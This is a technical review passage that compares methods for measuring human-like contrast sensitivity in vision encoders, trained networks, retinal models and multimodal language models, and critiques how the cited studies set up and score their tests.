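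Cai and colleagues also assumed that the image is viewed at 60 pixels per degree of visual angle, which makes a 224-pixel image about 3.7 degrees wide. A grating of 4 cycles per degree then has one cycle every 15 pixels. At 30 pixels per degree, the same grating would have 2 cycles per degree. They acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary and can shift a model's curve along the frequency axis. The shape of the curve is therefore better evidence than the location of its peak.

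### Nine tests and how to score them

Six of the nine tests concern detection on a plain background, two concern masking (one pattern making another harder to see), and one concerns the apparent contrast of clearly visible patterns.

| Test pattern | What varies besides its contrast |
|---|---|
| Grey Gabor patch | Spatial frequency, 0.5 to 32 cycles per degree |
| Grey noise limited to a band of frequencies | Spatial frequency, same range |
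| Red-green Gabor patch | Spatial frequency, same range |
| Yellow-violet Gabor patch | Spatial frequency, same range |
| Grey Gabor patch | Background luminance, 0.1 to 200 cd/m² |
| Grey Gabor patch | Radius, 0.1 to 1 degree |
| Gabor patch on a matching grating | Contrast of the grating |
| Gabor patch on noise | Contrast of the noise |
| Visible grating | Spatial frequency, 0.25 to 25 cycles per degree |

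For detection, the human reference is *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), a model that predicts human thresholds from properties such as colour, size, luminance and spatial frequency. Cai and colleagues note that it combines data from 18 studies. The references for the other tests come from classic experiments.

An encoder without noise has no threshold, so Cai and colleagues checked how S changes around the human threshold. They took 20 points along the human curve, multiplied each threshold by ten factors from 0.5 to 2, and calculated the rank correlation between the 200 factors and the 200 values of S. A perfect model would have a correlation of 1, with the same S at the human threshold for every frequency, a higher S at twice the threshold and a lower S at half. Because rank correlation depends only on order, a model could be ten times less sensitive than people at every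 frequency and still score 1.

For the contrast of visible patterns, the score is the typical error in the logarithm of contrast, so lower is better. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Gabor detection by frequency | Masking by a grating | Masking by noise | Error in contrast matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2, base size | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.271 |
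| DINOv2, large size | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.260 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, LAION data | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.352 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI data | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.548 |
| SAM, largest size | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.549 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.260 |

(Both DINOv2 rows are for versions with "registers", extra inputs that the network can use as working space.)

### Detection on a plain background

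None of the encoders gave a constant S along the human CSF. DINOv2 and the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion responded most to intermediate frequencies, as people do, but their curves did not match the human one. The responses of OpenCLIP and SAM-2 varied irregularly with frequency.

A middling score means little, since raw pixels score 0.47 despite having an almost flat CSF. Their CSF is almost flat because the angle between a blank and a grating depends on the grating's contrast but hardly at all on its frequency. They still score 0.47 because S rises with contrast at each frequency. Only nine of the 43 encoders score higher than raw pixels. Raw pixels also score 0.90 when the patch's size varies, because a larger patch changes more pixels, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that an encoder pools information across space as humans do.

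Cai and colleagues describe the encoders' responses to colour as less regular than their responses to grey patterns. The encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an exception, scoring 0.84 for red-green and 0.81 for yellow-violet. This fits Akbarinia and colleagues' finding that networks trained to compress and reproduce images, as this encoder was, have some of the most human-like CSFs. However, the same encoder scores only 0.35 on grey Gabor patches, and the encoder of a later Stable Diffusion version scores below 0.4 on both colour pairs.

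Even ColorVideoVDP, whose design includes castleCSF, scores only 0.55 on the grey patches. It scored 0.89 on a similar test in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which used larger images and a darker background. The score evidently depends on such settings as well as on the model.

### Masking

A faint pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern of similar frequency and orientation. In people, a very faint background has little effect or even helps, but once the background exceeds its own detection threshold, the stronger it is, the stronger the test pattern must be to be seen. Cai and colleagues reproduced this with a Gabor patch placed either on a grating of the same frequency and phase or on noise. They compared the background alone with the background plus the patch.

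DINOv2 and some versions of OpenCLIP came close to the human data. With the grating background, all eight DINOv2 encoders scored above 0.72. The only others above 0.7 were two of the 14 OpenCLIP encoders. The two OpenCLIP encoders in the table have the same architecture but different training data, and they scored 0.88 and 0.40, so architecture alone does not produce masking.

This is the strongest of Cai and colleagues' positive results, because the distance measure alone cannot produce it. Adding a faint patch changes the pixels by about the same amount whether the background is plain or striped, and raw pixels score only 0.51. Hammou and colleagues found the same pattern of high scores for masking and a low score for detection with a different network and a distance that is not an angle. They ran similar tests on 34 measures of image quality, including LPIPS, which sums weighted differences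 between the features of a network trained on photographs. The version based on AlexNet scored 0.88 for masking by a grating and 0.84 for masking by noise, but only 0.39 for detection.

Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs often contain patterns on top of other patterns but rarely contain barely visible patterns on uniform backgrounds, so training gives a network far more opportunity to learn about masking.

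### Contrast constancy

The CSF describes patterns at the limit of visibility, but not clearly visible ones. When people adjust one grating to match the apparent contrast of another, they set nearly the same physical contrast even if the frequencies differ, provided that both gratings are well above threshold. This effect, called contrast constancy, keeps an object's appearance stable as the viewer walks away, even though its details become finer on the retina. For faint gratings, the matches follow the CSF.

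To imitate this experiment, Cai and colleagues measured S between a blank and a reference grating of 5 cycles per degree, at eight contrasts. For a grating of another frequency, they found the contrast c that gives the same S:

minimise over c: [ S(reference grating, blank) − S(test grating at contrast c, blank) ]²

They found that only DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly followed the human data. Both responded too weakly to stripes coarser than 1 cycle per degree.

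But raw pixels show constancy without any training. S hardly depends on frequency, so the matching contrast is close to the reference contrast everywhere. The error for raw pixels is 0.266, and only one of the 43 encoders has a lower error. If the logarithms are base 10, this is a typical error of a factor of 1.8, most of which must come from faint gratings, for which people lack constancy. DINOv2's good result may therefore mean that its training preserved a property of the image that SAM's training lost.

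### Which readout biases the result?

Cai and colleagues argue that a classifier trained to compare contrast biases the CSF. They have a point, because the weight the classifier gives each feature depends on its training images. In natural images, coarse patterns have more contrast than fine ones, so features that respond to coarse patterns are likely to be the most useful for comparing photographs, and the classifier may rely on them. Some of the loss of sensitivity to fine stripes could then come from the classifier's training photographs rather than from the network.

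A hypothetical network with three features shows how much two readouts can differ. A blank produces feature values of (10, 0, 0), coarse stripes activate the second feature, and fine stripes activate the third feature twice as strongly as coarse stripes activate the second. A readout trained on photographs gives the features weights of 0, 3 and 1.

| Grating at contrast 0.1 | Features | S from the blank | Change in the readout's total |
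|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | (10, 0.4, 0) | 0.013 | 1.2 |
| Fine | (10, 0, 0.8) | 0.025 | 0.8 |

The network is twice as sensitive to fine stripes as to coarse ones when measured by the angle, but one and a half times as sensitive to coarse stripes as to fine ones when measured by the readout. Both results are correct, since the two methods measure the same features in different ways.

However, the angle is not a neutral choice either, because Cai and colleagues tried several distance measures, including the Euclidean distance, and kept the one whose results agreed best with the human data. They also tried other formulas for contrast matching and chose the one that gave the best constancy across the models. They describe denominators in the formula that normalise contrast across frequencies, but the printed formula has none. If the calculation included this normalisation, it could have made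 the models look more constant than they are.

Human data thus influenced the test without a trained readout, whereas Akbarinia and colleagues' readout learned only from images. Choosing among a few distance formulas can distort the results much less than fitting a million weights can. But the choice favours human-like results, so it weakens Cai and colleagues' positive findings more than their negative one, that no encoder followed the human CSF even with the most favourable distance they tried.

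A distance also treats every feature alike, while the later stages of a network do not. A layer that recognises objects may ignore a large change in one group of features and depend on a small change in another. Vila-Tomás, Hernandez-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision*, point out that a classifier in effect applies its own distance measure, so different readouts are likely to give different answers. They consider the choice of distance and the choice of readout both arbitrary.

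The two readouts also perform differently on raw pixels. The angle between raw images detects any grating above zero contrast, but a linear readout of raw pixels can't exceed 75% accuracy if phase is random and the grating comes first as often as second, for the same reason as in the two-class orientation task. A trained readout that exceeds 75% must therefore be using something the network computed, whereas a large angle need not involve any useful computation.

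How much of the disagreement comes from the readout is hard to determine, because the studies also differed in other ways:

- Akbarinia and colleagues tested several layers of each network and found the human-like CSF at different depths. Cai and colleagues used each encoder's output. A network could have a human-like CSF in an early layer and lose it by the end, and a search through many layers also has more chances to find a match.
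- An upside-down U counts as human-like in one study, while the other requires S to be constant along a specific human curve. DINOv2 meets the looser standard for grey patterns but not the stricter one.
- The 240 networks had learned a wide range of tasks, including noise removal, which produced some of the best matches. Most of Cai and colleagues' encoders were large general-purpose models.

Applying both readouts to the same layers of the same networks, with the same gratings, would isolate the effect of the readout. Until then, the two main findings are compatible. Many networks contain a combination of features whose sensitivity resembles the human CSF, but in the encoders that Cai and colleagues tested, changes in the output as a whole do not match what people can see. Neither finding shows how close a network comes to the best detection possible given the noise in the image.

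### Colour thresholds by feature distance

Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, applied feature distance to small differences in colour, using uniform patches and about 50 encoders. People cannot tell a reference colour from the colours inside an ellipse around it. For each reference, Ehab and colleagues sampled 250 colours inside the ellipse and 250 just outside, then selected the 250 of these 500 whose features were closest to those of the reference. Their score is the number of colours in both the selected set and the ellipse, divided by the number in either.

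The best encoder scored about 0.22, and Ehab and colleagues conclude that agreement with people is weak. But this score is implausibly low, because picking 250 of the 500 colours at random would put about 125 inside the ellipse, for a score of 125/375, or 0.33. The calculation probably differed from the published description, and until someone explains the difference, the scores are not good evidence about colour thresholds. As with raw pixels in the contrast tests, a simple baseline would have revealed the problem.

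### Ten facts instead of one curve

Vila-Tomás, Malo and colleagues propose testing networks on ten established facts about early vision. These include the CSFs for grey and coloured patterns, sensitivity to different wavelengths of light, and how responses to brightness and contrast level off as the stimulus becomes stronger. The last three facts concern how a background's contrast, spatial frequency and orientation affect the visibility of a pattern in front of it. The group first presented the idea in 2022 and is now extending the list to 20.

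The tests of context go further than Cai and colleagues' masking tests. In people, a background hides a pattern best when it has the same orientation as the pattern, and much less when the two are at right angles. A network that responded less to any addition to a busy image could do well with a single background, but it would fail when the orientation changed because it would show equal masking at every orientation.

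Vila-Tomás and colleagues compared three networks, using the Euclidean distance between the responses to a background with and without the test pattern:

- BioMultiLayer is a chain of four stages that follow classical models of human vision, with some of its parameters set by psychophysical experiments.
- PerceptNet has a similar design, but it learned its parameters by predicting how people rate distorted images.
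- Bio-U-Net uses the same kind of encoder as PerceptNet, but trained to divide images into labelled regions.

They judged BioMultiLayer to be the most human-like overall, which is unsurprising because some of the facts were built into it. Comparing the other two networks is more informative because they share a design but were trained for different goals. At the same stage, PerceptNet had one channel that responded positively to all visible wavelengths and two that opposed some colours to others, broadly as in human vision. Bio-U-Net's first channel was very noisy, and the responses of its other two were shifted away from zero. Its responses to brightness on different backgrounds were also noisy and in the wrong order.

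Even within BioMultiLayer, the results depended on which layer was read out, and no single layer was the most human-like on both tests. Sensitivity to wavelength was human-like in the first layer, where the designers had put it, and less so in the last. On the brightness test, the last layer, unlike the first, reproduced the human tendency to see small differences best when the brightness is close to that of the background.

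Vila-Tomás and colleagues also explain why finding information in a layer is not enough to show that it models the brain well. The retina already contains all the visual information that later stages use, and a sufficiently complex readout could extract it, but nobody would call the retina a good model of the whole visual brain. They therefore recommend the simplest possible readout.

Their scoring is partly subjective because, for several facts, they judge by eye whether the curves have the right shape and order, and then rate the model's similarity to people. This can quickly reveal a gross error and suggest what to fix, but it can't reliably rank two networks that are both nearly right. Another way to avoid choosing a layer and a distance is to ask a model that produces language whether it sees the pattern, as Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2026) did in *Contrast sensitivity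 in multimodal large language models*.

### Blurring photographs to match human sight

If image models use fine details that people barely see, removing those details should make the models behave more like people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* by blurring photographs before giving them to trained models. Their test uses the models' own object labels, so it doesn't need a trained readout or a feature distance.

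The photographs come from a benchmark called model-vs-human, in which people saw distorted images for 200 milliseconds each and sorted them into 16 categories. The main measure is error consistency, which asks whether a model and a person fail on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 80% of images and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

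A second measure, shape bias, uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. It is the proportion of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Same model, images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
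| Same model, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The best blur had a width (standard deviation) of 2.5 pixels. At the 3-degree size at which people saw the images, this blur preserves 92% of the contrast at 2 cycles per degree but only 11% at 10. Blurring or shrinking the images helped almost all the other models that Wolff and colleagues tested. Imagen, an image generator, had held the record for error consistency at 0.31. Other researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made it more human-like, but Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which is a simpler explanation for its performance.

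The finding is sound, although some of the gain in error consistency (κ) may come from the change in accuracy. Two observers can reach a high κ only if they make a similar number of errors, and the best blur lowered the model's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the human average. Any distortion that caused more errors might therefore have helped a little. Wolff and colleagues provide some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. They used an algorithm to search for the filter that maximised error consistency, and the resulting filter also removed mostly fine detail, reaching 0.38. But they fitted and scored the filter on the same images, so that figure is somewhat optimistic.

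Human sensitivity shifts towards coarser patterns when an image appears only briefly. Wolff and colleagues filtered the images with the human contrast sensitivity function for 200-millisecond presentations and obtained an error consistency of 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur.

Wolff and colleagues, citing Akbarinia and colleagues and Li and colleagues, explain the benefit by proposing that networks already have a human-like CSF for long viewing and that the filter adjusts it to a brief glimpse. Cai and colleagues' results suggest a different explanation, in which the models lack a human-like CSF at any viewing time and the filter supplies part of it. OpenCLIP, which Wolff and colleagues used for their main experiments, was among the models with the most irregular responses across frequencies.

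Testing people with longer viewing times could help distinguish the two explanations, because blurring should then stop helping if the first is correct. Wolff and colleagues consider this impractical because, with more time, people move their eyes and make few errors, mostly through lapses of attention or slips of the hand.

The paper also left open whether blurring improves a model's neural prediction score. Brain-Score, a platform that compares models with neural recordings, rescales images in a way that conflicts with the blur filter, and the best blur could differ between recordings made with different viewing times.

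## Detecting gratings as well as an ideal observer

Reith and Wandell (2019, revised 2020) trained whole networks to detect patterns in simulated photon noise and measured how close they came to an ideal observer, the best possible detector. Their main network came within 3% of the ideal sensitivity for gratings, but reached only about a third of it for irregular textures.

### The best possible decision about a known pattern

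The ideal observer for this task uses the exact appearance of the target and the exact statistics of the noise. Suppose that pixel i catches α_i photons on average when the image is blank and β_i when it contains the target. With Poisson noise, the probability of counting N photons when the mean is λ is

P(N) = e^(−λ) · λ^N / N!

The noise at each pixel is independent, so the probability of a whole image is the product of the probabilities for its pixels. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the image if the target is present, divided by its probability if the target is absent. The factorials cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is

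L = Σ ( N_i · ln(β_i/α_i) − (β_i − α_i) )

If targets and blanks are equally common, no rule makes fewer errors than answering "present" whenever L is above zero.

In a four-pixel example of the calculation, a blank gives an average of 100 photons per pixel, and the target is a coarse grating with a contrast of 0.1.

| Pixel | Mean for a blank | Mean for the target | Photons counted | Contribution to L |
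|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 114 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 97 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 100 | 110 | 104 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 100 | 90 | 87 | 0.83 |

Pixels 2 and 3 weakly favour a blank, but the total is 1.39. Since e^1.39 is about 4, these counts are about four times as likely with the target as without it, so the ideal observer answers "present".

Its sensitivity follows from how far L shifts when the target appears, relative to how much L varies from trial to trial:

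d′ = Σ(β_i − α_i) · ln(β_i/α_i) / √( ½ Σ(α_i + β_i) · ln²(β_i/α_i) )

For the four pixels, d′ is 2.0, which corresponds to 84% correct answers. For faint patterns, d′ is proportional to the contrast and to the square root of the number of photons. The simulated sensor had 238 × 238 pixels with about 300 photons each, so without lens blur a grating would reach a d′ of 1.5 at a contrast of 0.05%. Such a grating changes the expected count at a pixel by less than 1% of the noise's standard deviation.

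L is a weighted sum of the pixel counts plus a constant, so a linear classifier on the raw pixels could match the ideal observer as long as the phase of the grating never changes. In the orientation task for the mouse twins, the phase was random, so a linear classifier could not match the ideal observer.

### How close the networks came

Reith and Wandell used ResNet-18, one of the architectures that Lima and colleagues later used in their twins. They trained a separate network from random weights for each pattern at each contrast, using 300,000 images. The target images for each network had the same pattern in the same place and differed only in their noise. They tested each network on 5,000 new images. For comparison, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the weighted sum of pixels that separates two classes by the widest margin. They trained the SVM on 10,000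 images because its performance stopped improving beyond that number.

The targets included gratings, discs, faces and textures. Simple rules called cellular automata generated the textures, some repeating and some irregular. The table shows how far each system's contrast sensitivity fell below the ideal.

| Pattern | ResNet-18 | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Gratings | 3% | 63% |
| Faces | 6% | About 67% |
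| Repetitive textures | 18% | 64% |
| Irregular textures | About 67% | About 67% |
| Grating with its pixels shuffled | 70% | About 63% |

These experiments need an ideal observer to distinguish a hard stimulus from a poor model. The network's sensitivity was 861 for one repetitive texture and 689 for another, while the ideal sensitivities were 1,213 and 824. The network therefore came closer to the ideal on the second texture (84%) than on the first (71%), even though its sensitivity was lower. The second texture is harder for any system, probably because the simulated lens blurs more of it away.

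Shuffling the pixels of a grating shows the same thing more directly. L is a sum over pixels, so it doesn't depend on where they are, and the ideal observer detects the shuffled grating as well as the original. The network lost 70% of the ideal sensitivity, and this loss was due entirely to the network because shuffling had not made the stimulus any harder.

Reith and Wandell attribute the loss to convolution. The first layer of ResNet-18 applies 64 filters, each 7 pixels wide, at every position in the image. This suits smooth or repeating patterns, but an irregular texture needs a different weight at each pixel. The first layer has only about 2% as many weights as the ideal observer needs, but the whole network has 11 million, so the obstacle is how the weights are arranged rather than their total number.

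The poor performance of the SVM needs a different explanation, because a linear rule could have been ideal. Reith and Wandell do not offer one, but their settings suggest it. They stopped the fitting after 1,000 steps, and each step of this kind of algorithm adjusts the influence of only two training images. The SVM's template therefore combines at most 2,000 images, and it still contains some of their noise. A simple model of such a template averages n target images and n blanks and subtracts one average from the other. Its sensitivity is approximately

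d′ = D² / √(D² + 2p/n)

where D is the d′ of the ideal observer and p is the number of pixels. With n = 1,000 and p = 56,644, d′ reaches 1.5 only when D is 4.1, a shortfall of 64%. That is almost exactly what the SVM showed, so its result probably reflects the fitting procedure and not a limit of linear classifiers.

For irregular textures, the same formula shows that simply averaging the network's 300,000 images would have given a template within about 12% of the ideal. The images contained enough information, but the network failed to extract it.

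Two older architectures, VGG-16 and AlexNet, did worse than ResNet-18 on complex patterns. Their sensitivity to faces was about half that of the ideal observer, and for some patterns they were less sensitive than the SVM. They needed a much lower learning rate to train at all, and Reith and Wandell note that other settings might have improved their results.

ResNet-18 also matched the ideal observer when a Gabor patch could appear in any of 16 places, although both became about half as sensitive as with one place. The SVM fell to about a quarter of its earlier sensitivity. With 16 possible places, the best rule is no longer linear, because it has to calculate a likelihood for each place and then combine them.

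All three networks are convolutional and date from 2012 to 2015. Transformers do not process an image with the same small filters throughout, so their weaknesses could be different.

### What full training tests

A readout trained on frozen features shows what information a network's earlier training made available, rather than what its architecture could learn if fully trained. A network that learned to detect gratings almost perfectly in Reith and Wandell's experiment might discard faint gratings altogether if it were trained only on photographs or neural responses.

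The two methods are most useful together. If a readout from a frozen ResNet-18 misses a pattern that the same architecture can learn to detect, the likely cause is the earlier training or the layers added to the network. If full training also fails, the architecture is more likely the cause. But only the frozen readout can test a digital twin, because retraining the twin's weights on gratings would replace the model of the neurons with a different network.

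An ideal observer calculated from the image sets an upper limit on performance for both methods, because no processing can add information about the target. It does not explain why a system falls short of that limit. For example, a fully trained network can fail because it never found the pattern during training. Reith and Wandell trained and tested each network at a single contrast, so at the lowest contrasts the networks had to learn from almost invisible targets. VGG-16 and AlexNet performed at chance on some gratings that the ideal observer could detect, but they might have detected them after learning from clearer ones.

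### Locating losses in the eye

Vision scientists use similar comparisons to find where the human visual system loses sensitivity. They simulate successive stages of the eye and train a classifier on each stage's output. *Asymmetries around the visual field* (Kupers, Benson and colleagues, 2022) did this for a Gabor patch tilted 15 degrees to either side of vertical. A linear SVM classified the tilt from the photons absorbed by the cones, the cones' electrical current, or the responses of midget ganglion cells, the most numerous neurons carrying signals out of the retina.

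| Stage | Contrast sensitivity | Advantage of horizontal over vertical positions |
|---|---|---|
| Photons absorbed by cones | 800–900 | 5% |
| Current in cones | 4 to 5 times lower | 15% |
| Midget ganglion cells | 70–90 | 18% |
| People | 30–50 | 40% |

The last column concerns a known asymmetry in human vision. People detect a pattern more easily to the left or right of where they are looking than at the same distance above or below it.

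The largest loss of sensitivity occurs when the cones convert light into current, which adds noise. The ganglion cells seem to bring the model close to human performance, but Kupers and colleagues had no physiological measurements to guide their choice of noise level at this stage. More noise would have brought the model even closer. The asymmetry is better evidence, because it hardly changed with the noise level. The retina accounts for less than half of the human asymmetry, so Kupers and colleagues conclude that the cortex must contribute the rest.

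A classifier is in some ways a more realistic observer than the ideal calculation. *Modeling visual performance differences ‘around’ the visual field*, which describes an earlier version of the model, points out that people are unlikely to know fully how every cone responds to every stimulus. In that version the phase of the patch varied and the simulated eye moved, so a linear classifier on the cone outputs would have failed. The model therefore gave the classifier the strength of each spatial frequency and orientation in the cone outputs, without the phase. This serves the same purpose as adding the squared outputs of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart.

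The classifier introduces losses of its own, as the SVM did in Reith and Wandell's study. Kupers and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the responses over time, which gave the classifier fewer inputs. Ratios of sensitivity between stages are still more trustworthy than the sensitivities themselves, because a similar loss at every stage cancels out.

In *An image-computable spatio-chromatic receptive field model of the midget retinal ganglion cell*, Cottaris, Wandell and Brainard (2026) used the noise-free responses as templates instead of training a classifier. They calculated one CSF from the cones and another from the ganglion cells that the cones feed. At the centre of gaze, the cones' sensitivity to light-dark gratings was highest for the coarsest stripes. The ganglion cells' sensitivity dropped slightly for coarse stripes, because each cell subtracts the signal of a surrounding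 region from the signal at its centre. The wiring of the retina therefore explains some of the upside-down U shape of the human CSF.

As stripes become finer, people lose sensitivity to red-green gratings faster than to light-dark ones, but the simulated ganglion cells were about equally sensitive to fine stripes of both kinds. The model therefore also helps to rule out the cells' receptive fields as the cause of people's faster loss for red-green gratings. Cottaris and colleagues set the noise level arbitrarily, so only the relative sensitivities are meaningful.

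### Networks in place of an ideal observer

For many tasks, nobody can calculate the ideal observer, so researchers now use trained networks instead. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) calls these networks "approximate ideal observers" because someone may always find a better one.

In *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, Zhu and Baldwin (2026) first tried the method on naming one of four letters in noise, a task with a known ideal observer. They generated 100 random convolutional architectures, kept the best 20 and trained them from scratch. The amount of noise these networks tolerated did not differ significantly from the ideal observer's (p = 0.19).

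That is weak evidence of a match. The published statistics fit a comparison of one ideal threshold with 20 network thresholds, 19 of which were on the same side of the ideal. With one value compared against 20, p could not have fallen below about 0.095 even if every network had been worse than the ideal. The networks also varied considerably. People tolerated 51% as much noise as the networks did on average, but only 29% as much as the best network.

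Zhu and Baldwin then used networks to judge human performance on a task with no known ideal observer, in which they scrambled the positions of the small patterns that made up letters. People tolerated 7% to 10% as much scrambling as the best network did, depending on the type of scrambling. If the ideal observer is better than that network, human efficiency is even lower.

Researchers in medical imaging face the same difficulty. *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* describes adding convolutional layers to a network until its detection performance stops improving, then treating the result as an approximation of the ideal observer. But a network's performance can level off well below the ideal, as ResNet-18's did at about a third of the ideal sensitivity for irregular textures.

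*Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation via Denoising Score Matching for Signal-Known-Exactly Detection Tasks* (2026) takes a different approach, in which the network learns what images without a target look like and never trains on the detection task. If a known target s simply adds to the image g, the log likelihood ratio compares how probable the image is as a blank with and without s subtracted:

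ln p(g − s) − ln p(g) = −∫₀¹ s · ∇ln p(g − ts) dt

Here p is the probability of an image without a target. As t goes from 0 to 1, the right-hand side gradually removes the target and adds up the changes in log probability. A network trained to remove noise can supply the gradient ∇ln p, because its corrections point towards more probable images. The same network works for any known target.

On randomly varying lumpy backgrounds, this method performed close to the ideal observer and much better than the Hotelling observer, the best linear rule. Random backgrounds make the ideal rule nonlinear, so even a perfectly fitted linear classifier would fall short of it, unlike in Reith and Wandell's grating task.

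## Asking multimodal language models whether they see a pattern

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text and replies in words, so a researcher can ask it whether it sees a pattern, just as they would ask a person. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured contrast sensitivity functions (CSFs) this way in eight models with published weights. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and have about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Some had CSFs with roughly the same shape as the human CSF, but none of those also matched its height.

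### From "yes" and "no" to a curve

Each image contained noise filtered to a narrow band of spatial frequencies, a type of stimulus that Cai and colleagues had also used. The images were 256 pixels wide, with a mean luminance of 40 cd/m². At the assumed 64 pixels per degree, each covered four by four degrees. The finest pattern, at 32 cycles per degree, had two pixels per cycle, the fewest that can represent a cycle.

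Contrast took 160 equally spaced values from 0 to 0.8. At each combination of frequency, contrast and wording, the model received ten images with different random noise and a question such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" Hernández-Cámara and colleagues plotted the proportion of "yes" answers against the contrast c and fitted a Weibull curve:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

This is the same kind of curve that Britten and colleagues fitted to their monkeys' choices, except that it starts at 0% instead of 50%. The threshold is the contrast at which P reaches 50%, which is α · (ln 2)^(1/β). With α = 0.05 and β = 2, the threshold is 0.042 and the sensitivity is 24. Averaging over the 25 wordings gave one CSF per model.

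### Human shape without human height

The human reference was the Standard Spatial Observer, a published model of human contrast sensitivity. The correlation in the table compares the shapes of the two curves, and the error is the root-mean-square difference in sensitivity.

| Model | Correlation with human CSF | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
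| Magma 8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

The two models whose curves have the most human-like shape also have the largest errors, which is possible because correlation doesn't depend on a curve's height. Three of the errors are suspiciously close together, between 131.2 and 131.6. A model with almost no sensitivity would have an error equal to the root-mean-square height of the human curve, whatever the shape of its own curve, so these three models probably have very little sensitivity by human standards. LLaVA-1.5 comes closest to the human curve in height, but its error is still 83% of the largest.

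Model size does not explain the differences. The smaller model has the better shape in the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families, but the larger one does in InternVL2.5. The correlations also depend on the assumed number of pixels per degree, as in the tests by Cai and colleagues.

### Twenty-five ways to ask

Ten of the wordings vary the noun ("structure", "design", "motif"), ten add an adjective ("detectable", "evident"), and five change the word order. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured the effect of wording with two statistics, the entropy of the answers and the proportion of pairs of wordings that produce the same answer. For yes/no questions, the entropy runs from 0 bits, when all wordings produce the same answer, to 1 bit, when the answers split evenly. If 20 wordings produce a "yes" and five a "no", the entropy is 0.72 bits and the agreement is 67%.

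The answers of the two InternVL2.5 models depended heavily on the wording of the question, while those of LLaVA-1.5 were more stable. Neither statistic measures how much the threshold changed. Both are averages over all contrasts, and 140 of the 160 contrast levels are above 0.1, where many patterns should be obvious whatever the wording. The averages may therefore understate how much the answers vary near threshold.

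Part of the effect has little to do with vision, because the questions differ in meaning. For these stimuli, the correct answer to "Is there a noise on the image?" is "yes", but a careful observer could see the noise clearly and still deny that it is a "motif". A pattern also has to be stronger to be "evident" than to be "detectable".

### Predicting errors on photographs

If the CSF describes what a model relies on, disturbing the frequencies at the CSF's peak should do the most harm. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested this with Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily recognised categories. In one experiment they weakened a single frequency band, and in the other they added random noise limited to a single band. They call the noise "adversarial", although they did not optimise it to fool the models. Within each experiment, they matched the disturbances to change the pixels by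 the same root-mean-square amount, whichever band they targeted.

In both experiments, accuracy fell most at the frequencies where the model's CSF peaked. The more sensitive model lost more accuracy, and adding noise reduced accuracy more than filtering did. However, the reported results cover only two models, InternVL3 2B and 8B, which were selected because their CSFs peak at intermediate frequencies.

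Equal pixel changes may also favour this result. Photographs have much more contrast in coarse patterns than in fine ones, so removing a fixed amount takes a much smaller share of the coarse content than of the fine. Coarse noise is likewise weak relative to the photograph's own coarse structure. Coarse disturbances might therefore do little harm to any model, whatever its CSF. This doesn't explain why fine disturbances also did less harm, so the CSF may well have some predictive value. Comparing models whose CSFs peak at different frequencies would be a better test, since each should be most vulnerable at its own peak.

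### Is a verbal answer a more natural readout?

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues consider the earlier ways of measuring a network's CSF arbitrary. They say that results from a trained classifier mix what the network perceives with what the classifier can do, and that there is no evidence for the assumption behind feature distances, that perception follows them. Asking a model whether it sees a pattern requires neither a classifier nor a feature distance, and it works on models whose internal activity is inaccessible.

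A verbal answer is also a readout, one that the developer trained. If a model answers "no", its visual part may have lost the pattern, or its language part may have failed to report it. The answer is the right measure of what a user will be told, but it can't show what the visual features contain. The experimenter also has to choose the wording of the question, much as experimenters using other methods have to choose a distance.

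CLIP and SigLIP2 match images to captions and do not converse, so Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared each image with two captions, such as "a flat image" and "an image with a pattern". They counted the caption whose features were more similar to the image's as the answer. This method relies on a distance between features, which is the kind of measure they criticise.

### Sensitivity and readiness to say "yes"

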